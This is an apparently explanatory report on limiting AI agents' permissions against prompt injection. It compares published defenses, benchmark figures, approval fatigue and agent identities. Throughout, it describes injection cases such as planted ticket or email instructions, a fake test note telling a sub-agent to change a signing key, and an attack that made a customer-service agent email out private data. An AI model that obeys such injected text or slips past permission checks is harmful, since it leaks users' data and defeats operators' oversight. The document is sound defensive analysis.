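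The order in which an agent reads and acts also affects what it is allowed to do. An agent that must pay a bill and read an outsider's email could pay the bill first. Dana's agent could handle each ticket in a separate run, so that each run starts with Dana's full permissions and drops only to those of one customer. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. It can't help with a refund, or with any single action that depends on text by someone who isn't allowed to perform that action. They make no claim about how much useful work an agent can still do under their rule, but measurements exist for systems that apply a coarser version of it, in which text is either trusted or untrusted.

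### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, rather than lowering the agent's permissions as it reads. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trace this separation to Dual LLM, a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

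Suppose Dana asks an agent to summarise the three newest tickets and send the summary to a manager. One model, the planner, receives Dana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the tickets. It writes a short program that fetches the three tickets, has them summarised, and sends the result to the manager. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the tickets in variables and never shows their contents to the planner. A second model, which has no tools, reads the tickets and writes the summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks the operator's policy before every tool call.

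A hidden instruction in one of the tickets can still ruin the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the tickets elsewhere, because the planner finished the program before any ticket was opened.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Its security test adds injections to these tasks that try to make the agent do something else. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on this benchmark. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, so the adaptation may have caused some of CaMeL's failures.

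Other tests also found a large drop in completed tasks, though. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's policy checks reduced it to 18 of 48 tasks, about half as many as the paper's own agent completed. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies on. TypeGuard, which has similar policies, fell from 15 to 8 on the same tasks. Its developers say many of them "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If so, better engineering won't recover those tasks, because they require what the policy forbids.

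Fixing the program in advance also has a practical drawback. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, had to add these descriptions to every tool in its tests, but treats this as a modest, one-time job.

A fixed program doesn't protect the values that pass through it either. Baya, a web agent described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), also fixes its workflow before untrusted text can change it. A malicious page can't add operations, but it might change a value or influence which planned branch the agent takes. The paper treats this manipulation as outside the scope of its defence.

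### FIDES: labels that follow the data

A planner that never receives the results of its tool calls can't respond to them. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), relaxes this restriction. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole.

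Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a bank payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced it. Data may go only to recipients on its list of permitted readers. The second policy would have blocked the copy in the ServiceNow test, because the user who opened INC0000002 was not a permitted reader of INC0000001.

An ordinary agent with these labels behaves much like a program under the low-water-mark rule. As soon as it reads an outsider's email, its whole conversation becomes untrusted and it loses the right to take consequential actions. FIDES delays this by putting data that would lower the conversation's label into a variable, while leaving trusted results in view. The planner can pass the variable to a tool by name or have an isolated model process it. The planner can also read the variable's contents, but it then loses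 the same right as the ordinary agent.

A compromise is possible when the planner needs only a little information from the text. If a user wants a calendar entry made for any meeting request in three new emails, an isolated model can read them and answer yes or no to whether they contain one. The planner sees only this answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer or a false date, but can't choose a different tool.

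FIDES can also record integrity as a set of possible writers, which is the same information as W in the author limit, but the tests used only the two labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted everywhere if any injection in AgentDojo used it, so the body of every email was untrusted, even in emails from the user's own colleagues.

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the policies on, none succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent with the same labels. AgentDojo counted a few successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that the policy had blocked the action or that the action was harmless. The policy provides the security, and the variables preserve some usefulness. The next table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack, using GPT-4o.

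| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Label checks stopped the ordinary agent from completing about half of the office tasks it could otherwise do, and most of the Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of this lost work in every area except travel, where many tools may run on untrusted text as long as nothing confidential leaks. The variables only hindered the agent there, because GPT-4o often handled them badly. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the result for travel from 41% to 68%.

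Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes with variables. But Costa and colleagues examined the failures with GPT-4o and found that most happened because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The file is untrusted, so once the agent has read it, the policy forbids the payment, however good the model is.

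### Prismata: labelling a web page from the outside in

CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with a clear meaning, such as one that sends an email to a named recipient. A web agent mostly clicks on things, and the same click command can buy a bow tie, reply to a review or reset a password, depending on which page element it refers to. Working out what a click will do requires reading the page, which may contain the attacker's text. In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to label the page without exposing the labelling model to that text.

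A web page is a tree of nested elements. For each button, link or form field, Prismata gives a model only the user's task and the chain of elements from the root to that element. The model then decides whether the task requires the element. An injection in a product review can't influence the decision about a password button, because the review isn't in that button's chain.

Some paths pass through text by outsiders, so a second procedure, based on Biba's model, reads each path from the root downwards. It fixes the label of each element before it reveals the next, and no element can have a higher label than the one that contains it. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below the heading as user content without reading it. Prismata then removes outsiders' content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Ordinary code rejects any click on an element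 that the labels don't allow.

Villa and colleagues checked how often this could go wrong on 5,664 real pages with about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% of the pieces lay on the path to something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 cases, about 0.1% of all the pieces, no heading or similar sign came first, so the labelling model might have read an attacker's text before it decided.

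The main test used pop-ups on simulated websites, designed to lure an agent running GPT-5.4-mini to a malicious site. Prismata cut the attacks' success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the share of tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the agent lost about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do. The labelling also raised the cost of running a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even with extensive reuse of earlier labels.

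This loss is much smaller than that of CaMeL or FIDES, but the test was easier in one respect. Few tasks depend on the contents of a pop-up, so Prismata could usually remove it without harm. Tasks that require the agent to read reviews are harder, and Villa and colleagues accept that a fake review may still persuade the agent to choose the wrong product. Their system also goes beyond the author limit by disabling the site's own buttons when the user's task doesn't call for them.

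### How much work isolation saves

The results confirm that an agent which loses its permissions after one outside email is of limited use. They also show that its usefulness depends heavily on whether the planner, the model that chooses the tools, has to read the email. Dana can have three tickets forwarded to a colleague without any model reading them. If she wants a summary, an isolated model has to read them, but the planner doesn't. In both cases the planner keeps Dana's permissions. If Dana asks the agent to do whatever the tickets require, the choice of tool depends on what the customers wrote, and isolation can't preserve the agent's permissions without letting customers direct how it uses them.

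People ask for this last kind of help more often in some kinds of work than in others. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo and found that the right sequence of actions depends on the data in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. AgentDojo's designers chose these tasks, so the figures are a better guide to which kinds of work are difficult than to what a company would lose.

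Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, think such tests overstate the loss. They acknowledge that agents with defences of this type complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents. But those undefended agents act without supervision, whereas real products often stop to request approval before anything consequential. A fair comparison would count those interruptions. An agent with labels needs approval only for actions that its policy doesn't already allow. In their tests, even a simple version needed up to a third fewer approvals than an agent without labels, without completing fewer tasks.

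Their own agent, Prudentia, also takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every necessary action, so they measure how often the agent interrupts its user but not how well the user judges its requests.

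Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. Suppose an email contains a list of ten jobs. If the agent reads it without endorsement, the agent becomes untrusted and needs approval for each job. If the user endorses the email first, the agent treats it as trusted and does all ten jobs without further approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested endorsement in its own agent and found that it let the agent complete tasks the policy would otherwise have blocked, with some loss of security.

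When a user endorses an email, its author gets the user's permissions. That is reasonable if the user knows the author and has read the whole email, but an email can contain text that the mail program doesn't display. The user would need to read everything the model receives before giving an endorsement that covers ten actions at once.

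## The case for limiting the agent to the task

An employee who asks an agent to summarise one document may also have the right to delete records and pay invoices. Under the user limit, the agent has both rights while it reads the document, and an instruction hidden in the text can make the agent use them. The task limit would remove both rights because the summary requires neither. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to each request.

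Let N(t) be the set of actions and resources that task t needs. The formula for the user limit then gets one more term:

allowed(u, a, t) = P(u) ∩ C(a) ∩ N(t)

Suppose the operator now lets Dana's agent send email and issue refunds as well as read tickets. Dana makes two requests about the same ticket.

| Dana's request | What the user limit leaves | What the task limit leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise ticket 412 | Read 10,000 tickets, email anyone, refund any order | Read ticket 412 |
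| Refund the order in ticket 412, up to $80 | Read 10,000 tickets, email anyone, refund any order | Read ticket 412, refund one order once, up to $80 |

If ticket 412 contains an instruction to collect passwords from other tickets, the task limit blocks it in both cases. In the second request, the author limit would block the refund once the agent had read the customer's ticket, but the task limit allows it because Dana asked for it. The drawback is that the customer's text keeps some influence, since a false order number in the ticket could still send $80 to the wrong person.

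A company already has a record of Dana's permissions, but not of N(t). Somebody has to work out which permissions a sentence of ordinary English implies, and that is most of the difficulty with the task limit.

### Tool lists, scopes and values

The simplest task limit is a fixed list of tools. An operator who builds an agent to summarise tickets can give it a tool for reading them and no other, and nothing the model reads will add another. Popular agent frameworks include this control, although the ones audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) do not check individual calls by default. A list of tools also doesn't limit which tickets the agent reads, so an agent asked to summarise one ticket could use the same tool to read others.

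With token scopes, the service that holds the data enforces the limit. Rules on values are finer still and can fix a recipient, a file path or a maximum amount. Surapani and colleagues also propose limiting how much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. An agent can also start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

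In practice, agents often have more access than their tasks need. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their own tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but its permissions covered 50 of the operations Gmail makes available to programs, when 32 would have been enough. The unneeded operations included changing and deleting emails. *SkillScope* (2026) reports a similar excess in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Models don't reliably compensate by choosing less powerful tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models with 544 scenarios, in which six of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

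MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates the smallest set of scopes for a job. It uses the scopes that services already publish for OAuth, the standard through which a user lets one program act in another. If every method that scope A permits is also permitted by scope B, MiniScope places A below B in a hierarchy. The agent then submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make, and a solver chooses the scopes that

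minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v permits. At least one selected scope must cover each call in the plan.

In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than necessary. Suppose the narrowest scope for one call permits six methods and the narrowest for another permits five, while a third scope permits seven methods, including both calls. Choosing separately gives a total of 11, but the solver finds the third scope, which gives a total of 7. The number of methods is only a rough measure of danger, however. Two scopes might also each be sufficient without either containing the other, and *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss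 whether their smallest set is the only one.

Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes for invented requests in ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models matched the solver in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. When the commercial models erred, they usually granted too much access. The solver and the permission checks added only 1–6% to the agent's running time, so there is little reason to have a model choose the scopes instead.

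The weak point is the plan, because the agent writes it. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to answer an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent so far has permission only to read mail, but it adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly finds the smallest set of scopes for the new plan, which now includes full access to the mailbox. MiniScope then asks the user to approve this access, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. If the user had already granted full access, MiniScope would not ask. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such attacks, or those that change only a value, such as a recipient.

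### The same request with two credentials

The harm that narrower permissions prevent is hard to measure because models behave differently from one run to the next. If an attack succeeds with broad permissions and fails with narrow ones, the permissions may have stopped it, or the model may have ignored the injection the second time. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) removed this uncertainty by recording a model's request once and replaying it under different permissions.

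The experiment had 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, a model fetched content containing an injection and then chose its next action. Hagverdiyev submitted the exact request for that action, from the same starting state, with a broad token and with three narrower arrangements. The first was a token that named the permitted actions and resources. The second also tied the token to a private key held by the agent's software, and the third had a separate program check the request against the permitted list.

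Five small open models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With the broad token, 1,649 of those requests went through and the rest failed for unrelated reasons, while none went through with the narrow permissions. Under the broad token, the share of decisions in which an injection led to harm ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the result under the narrow permissions was the same for all five models. The narrow permissions also didn't block any request that the task allowed.

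Hagverdiyev points out that zero is the expected result, because a working list refuses anything not on it. The private key and the separate program could not improve on zero, and the key is meant to protect against stolen tokens instead. The result is still useful because it separates obeying an injection from the consequences of obeying it, which most tests count as one event. The models obeyed the injections just as often in every condition, but the consequences differed.

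The experiment provides less evidence about how well agents work under such limits. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they completed the user's task correctly. A person had also written the correct permissions for every scenario in advance, and even those had gaps. In an earlier pilot, a model made a legitimate payment twice, and the permissions allowed it because they specified which payments could be made but not how many times.

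### Narrowing as the work is passed on

Permissions that a task needs at one step can be dangerous at another. This is clear in coding agents, many of which split a job between an orchestrator, which plans the work, and sub-agents, which carry it out. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a developer who asks such an agent to repair the failing tests in a login module. One sub-agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code.

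An attacker has planted a file that makes the tests print an official-looking note. The note says a signing key has changed and gives a new value to write into one of the project's source files. If the runner obeys, the attacker can forge logins. A task limit on the whole job would allow this edit, because repairing the module requires writing to source files.

CapScope, the system in the paper, gives each sub-agent its own permissions. A model is given only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes which folders the job needs to read or change and which commands it needs to run. Ordinary code checks this proposal and makes it a fixed limit before any agent opens a file. When the orchestrator hands out work, the code gives each sub-agent only the permissions that its subtask needs and the limit allows. The runner can run tests but not edit source files, so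 its attempt to replace the key fails, while the patcher can still fix the bug.

Bouras and colleagues tested the system on five small Python projects, with injections in five places, such as a README file or the output of a test. They ran each combination three times under four sets of permissions, using the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Bugs repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
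| No restriction | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped, because it covered commands known to be dangerous while the attackers asked for ordinary edits. A policy for the whole task stopped fewer than a third of the attacks. Most of the protection came from dividing the task's permissions among the sub-agents. The three attacks that still succeeded all came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. Injected text can influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, and so which permissions it grants within the overall limit.

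CapScope was slow, partly because sub-agents kept retrying actions it had refused. Its design also leaves gaps, since a permitted test command can run malicious code from the project itself, and CapScope doesn't try to keep data secret. Five small repairs with one model are weak evidence about large projects, where the first guess at the necessary permissions is more likely to be wrong.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply the same idea to office work and give exact rules for handing authority on. Each grant names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A sub-agent's grant G′ must fit inside its parent's grant G:

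data(G′) ⊆ data(G), operations(G′) ⊆ operations(G), destinations(G′) ⊆ destinations(G)

A sub-agent's grant must also have a purpose that falls within its parent's, and it must allow fewer further delegations. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it becomes invalid, so a sub-agent that starts late can't act on an old permission. A list of allowed destinations would not stop a late sub-agent from doing so.

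In the main test of DelegateGuard with a live model, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B worked on five kinds of office task, including sorting email and summarising contracts. Without restrictions, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. DelegateGuard reduced this to nine, and the agents completed all 45 runs that contained no attack. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the task is to post a comment that outsiders can read, so a compromised agent could include the secret in it.

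Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this type can prevent such a leak. Their proof concerns a monitor that decides by the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and history of a grant, but not by the content or length of the message. If the grant allows a destination that an outsider can read, the monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment sent there from one containing the secret. It has to allow the harmless comment for the task to succeed, so it allows the other as well. Narrowing authority is therefore enough to stop data reaching outsiders only if they can't read any of the permitted destinations. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination in a related test as internal, the leaks disappeared.

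Otherwise, something has to examine the content too, which is difficult to do well. In another of the paper's tests, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks, but agents completed only 20% of the harmless tasks, because many of those tasks required sending the same data to people entitled to it.

### Who writes the task's rules

An operator can write rules in advance that limit the agent to its task. People can review these rules before anyone uses the agent, and an injection can't rewrite them. They suit an agent that does the same few jobs every day. But a general assistant receives requests that its operator never foresaw, and a person can't write new rules for each one while the user waits.

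Mistakes in these rules can also let attacks succeed or block legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues left DelegateGuard's code unchanged and varied only the permissions granted at the top of the chain. With a correct grant, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added a single outside destination, such as an administrator might allow for convenience, 30 succeeded. When they left out the permission to transmit data, the system blocked every legitimate task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a compromise. The company sets the maximum permissions for each job role and forbids certain combinations of tools, and a classifier then narrows the permissions to suit the task.

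A model can also write the rules from the user's request, before it reads anything written by a stranger. CapScope sets its ceiling this way. An attacker could then influence the rules only through a file name that contains an instruction, which Bouras and colleagues didn't test. But the model can still misjudge the task. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the model had left out the permission to edit the file with the bug.

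Some requests don't contain enough information to write the agent's permission rules in advance. In the main example in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The request implies only a search for that email, but after reading it, the agent also needs to read recent messages and post a summary on Slack. A model that updates the policy at this point must read text that an attacker might have written, so it might add rules that the attacker wants.

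Progent lets a model propose the update but has ordinary code decide how to treat it. Its rules name a tool and set conditions on the values, for instance that a Slack message may go only to Alice. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. For each new policy P′, a logic solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a new policy at once if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Somebody has to approve any policy that allows something new. If an email got the model to add a rule allowing messages to an outside address, that rule would therefore need approval before it took effect.

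Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 39.9% of the time. A policy written only from the user's request, and never updated, lowered this to 2.5%. With updates, the rate was 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Handwritten rules for that benchmark stopped all of them.

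The 1.0% mostly reflects how seldom GPT-4o wrote the attacker's rule, because the researchers imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. This switches off the guarantee that permissions can't grow unnoticed. Attacks that told the policy-writing model to permit more tools raised the rate only slightly. That is good evidence about the model, but as with other evidence about models, a better attack might do more. The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent can't stop an attacker from influencing a choice that the task leaves open.

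The guarantee depends on someone refusing bad requests. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the workload seems manageable. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never add a malicious address or allow payments to any recipient.

### Asking the user

The user knows better than anyone what the task is, so most systems ask the user when their rules don't cover a case. This works only if the user reads the question. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would interrupt the user on 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was.

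People soon stop paying attention to frequent permission prompts, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But Hyrax, a website for developers, reports a separate test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

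An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic has since made this kind of review the default on several of its plans, though the company also gains when agents run longer without interruption. The classifier still missed about one dangerous command in nine, and because it is also a model, an attacker may learn to evade it. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that having a person click "approve" is safer.

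Even an attentive user could not properly assess some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever code that file contains.

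Users might do better if they decided in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the actions a model had flagged. The third first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

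The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group helped by a model. The gap with the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133.

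None of these actions came from an attacker, and some participants may have been glad of a lounge pass they hadn't requested. This is a problem for the task limit, because Yan counts an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, and people don't always want an assistant that does only what they asked. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, complained that agents did more than anyone had asked, even while staying within their permissions.

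Many products reduce the number of permission prompts with an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this silently widens what the agent may do. A permission granted for one task remains available in the next, even though nobody has judged whether that task needs it. In *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), such leftover approvals raised the success rate of prompt injections by up to 35.1 percentage points. An agent can therefore pass a check on every call and still violate least privilege over time, as *CreepScope* (2026) points out. MiniScope offers permissions that expire at the end of a session, which limits the problem without requiring a new decision for each call.

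Another option is to have the user approve the whole plan once. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may reject many plans because they are poor, not because they are dangerous, but they evidently read them. Before the agent opens ticket 412, Dana could approve a plan to read it and refund one order. If the ticket concerns two orders, the agent has to ask again, and Dana has to decide whether the customer or an attacker caused the second question.

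## The case for giving the agent an identity of its own

The user, author and task limits all start with the permissions of the person who prompted the agent, and can only remove some of them. A fourth view is that the agent should be a principal in its own right, with its own account, permissions and log entries. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) say organisations should treat agents as "first-class entities". Each agent would have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

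Most organisations don't yet give agents their own identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% treat agents as independent principals. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which give access to any program that presents them, and the rest let agents inherit a person's credentials. In spring 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. According to Enterprise Security Tech, it recommends a distinct identity for every agent.

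Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside companies. They outlined the project's scope, possible standards and use cases, and asked reviewers for advice on open problems, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. In a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) said the draft had drawn more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration was still at the planning stage then.

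### A mailbox but no password

Microsoft already sells accounts for agents as part of Entra, the system that many companies use to manage their employees' accounts. An agent identity holds the agent's permissions. An agent that has to work like a member of staff can also have a user account, with a mailbox, a place in the organisation chart and a name colleagues can mention in chats. Microsoft says this user account can't have a password, so nobody can share or steal one.

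The agent can get access tokens in two ways. It acts as itself when it runs scheduled jobs or sends mail from its own mailbox, using permissions that an administrator has given it. To work on a user's files or calendar, it exchanges a token from the user for one that lets it act on that user's behalf.

### Logs, shutdown and ceilings

If an agent deletes a ticket with Dana's credentials, the ticket system records that Dana deleted it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, calls this impersonation. It recommends delegation instead, where each request names both Dana and the agent. An investigator could then see that the agent deleted the ticket and look for an injection in the text it had just read. NIST considers such records essential in finance and health care, where organisations must be able to prove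 who carried out a transaction.

A separate identity helps the investigator only if the log makes it visible. Microsoft acknowledges that its audit logs don't distinguish agents by default. Actions by an agent's user account appear as a user's actions, and those by an agent identity appear as an ordinary program's. To identify agents' entries, an investigator has to use the account IDs in the log to look up each account's type.

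Shutting down an agent is also easier if it has its own identity. If Dana gave the agent her password, the company may have to change the password or suspend her account, and then Dana can't work either. A separate access token avoids this, but South notes that revoking an agent's current credentials doesn't remove its identity. Other systems may still have the agent registered and trust it, so South recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity everywhere. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on whether deleting an agent identity also deletes its user account or leaves behind an account that can't sign in.

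Agents with separate identities can still share credentials. In Microsoft's design, each agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials. Compass Security (2026) points out that anyone who obtains a blueprint's credentials may be able to use every agent created from it. Administrators might then have to stop all those agents, including ones that had never read an attacker's text.

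A company may also want to bar an agent from actions that its user is allowed to take. The formula for the user limit allows for this with the agent's ceiling, C(a), but a service can apply the ceiling only if it recognises the agent. If a request carries only Dana's credentials, the ticket system has to treat it as Dana's. If agents have their own identities, the company can set a rule in the ticket system that no agent may delete records, whoever prompted it. Microsoft says one purpose of its agent identities is to keep agents out of the most critical security roles, and Compass Security notes that Microsoft restricts which highly privileged roles an administrator can assign to them.

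### When the agent must do what its user cannot

Suppose Lee has forgotten a password and asks a help desk agent to reset it. Lee can't log in, so P(u) ∩ C(a) doesn't include resetting the password. A human help desk worker has the right to reset passwords and uses it for people who lack it, after checking who they are. An agent that does this job also needs its own right to reset passwords.

That right can be narrow. The operator could let the agent send a reset link to the address on file for an account, but not let it set a password or choose another address. A deceived agent could then send Lee an unwanted email, but it couldn't give Lee's account to a stranger, which is what happened to users in the Instagram takeovers.

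MITRE's entry for privileged and multi-user agents, AML.M0026, recommends role-based access control, which grants permissions according to a job, and attribute-based access control, which also considers facts such as a user's department or a file's sensitivity. It also calls for least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its designated tasks require. MITRE's entry for single-user agents caps the agent's permissions at the user's, but AML.M0026 does not, since that cap would prevent the help desk agent from doing its job. AML.M0026 also doesn't explicitly require a check on the person who makes the request. PromptRiskDB's reproduction of the entry describes the benefit as limiting what an attacker can do with a compromised agent's tools and data.

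### When nobody has prompted the agent

South gives the example of an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival. Over days or weeks, it orders equipment, creates an account in the personnel system and enrols the person in benefits. A manager may start the process, but an access token tied to the manager's login session would expire long before the end. South therefore recommends giving the agent a lasting identity of its own. If a signing bonus exceeds the normal limit, the agent can ask the person with authority to approve it and continue with the other steps in the meantime. South also warns that an identity that works in several systems for weeks is a valuable target for attackers.

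In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little code, administrators can require every tool an agent uses to run with the credentials of the person using the agent. Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background will then fail, because nobody is there to sign in.

Other agents start when something happens, such as the arrival of an email, and the person behind that event may be a stranger. MITRE's catalogue includes a test by the security company Zenity, which built a customer service agent in Copilot Studio. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's previous dealings with the company and emailed the details to a suitable consultant. Zenity's researchers emailed it injected instructions that made it first reveal which tools and data it had, then retrieve private customer data and send that data out by email. Microsoft blocked the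 prompts Zenity had used, but MITRE notes that others may still work.

Treating the sender as the prompting user would have stopped this attack, but it would also have kept the agent from doing its job, because customers have no right to search the company's records. The administrator could instead have given the agent an identity made for the job, with permission to read only the record that matches the sender's address and to send email only to the company's consultants. Senders can forge an address, so the restriction on recipients would provide most of the protection.

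### Three readers in one channel

People often share an agent in a chat channel, where everyone can see its answers, not only the person who asked. South describes a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may post them there.

Suppose the channel has three members: Priya (the chief financial officer), Omar (an engineer) and Lena (a designer). All three may read the staff handbook and the project budget. Priya may also read the salaries, and Omar may also read the server logs. Tom, who built and owns the agent, isn't in the channel. He may read the handbook and the server logs, but not the budget or the salaries. The table shows what the agent may use in its answer, depending on whose permissions apply.

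| Permissions applied | Priya asks | Omar asks | Lena asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest speaker's | Handbook, budget, salaries | Handbook, budget, server logs | Handbook, budget |
| Common to all readers | Handbook, budget | Handbook, budget | Handbook, budget |
| Owner's | Handbook, server logs | Handbook, server logs | Handbook, server logs |

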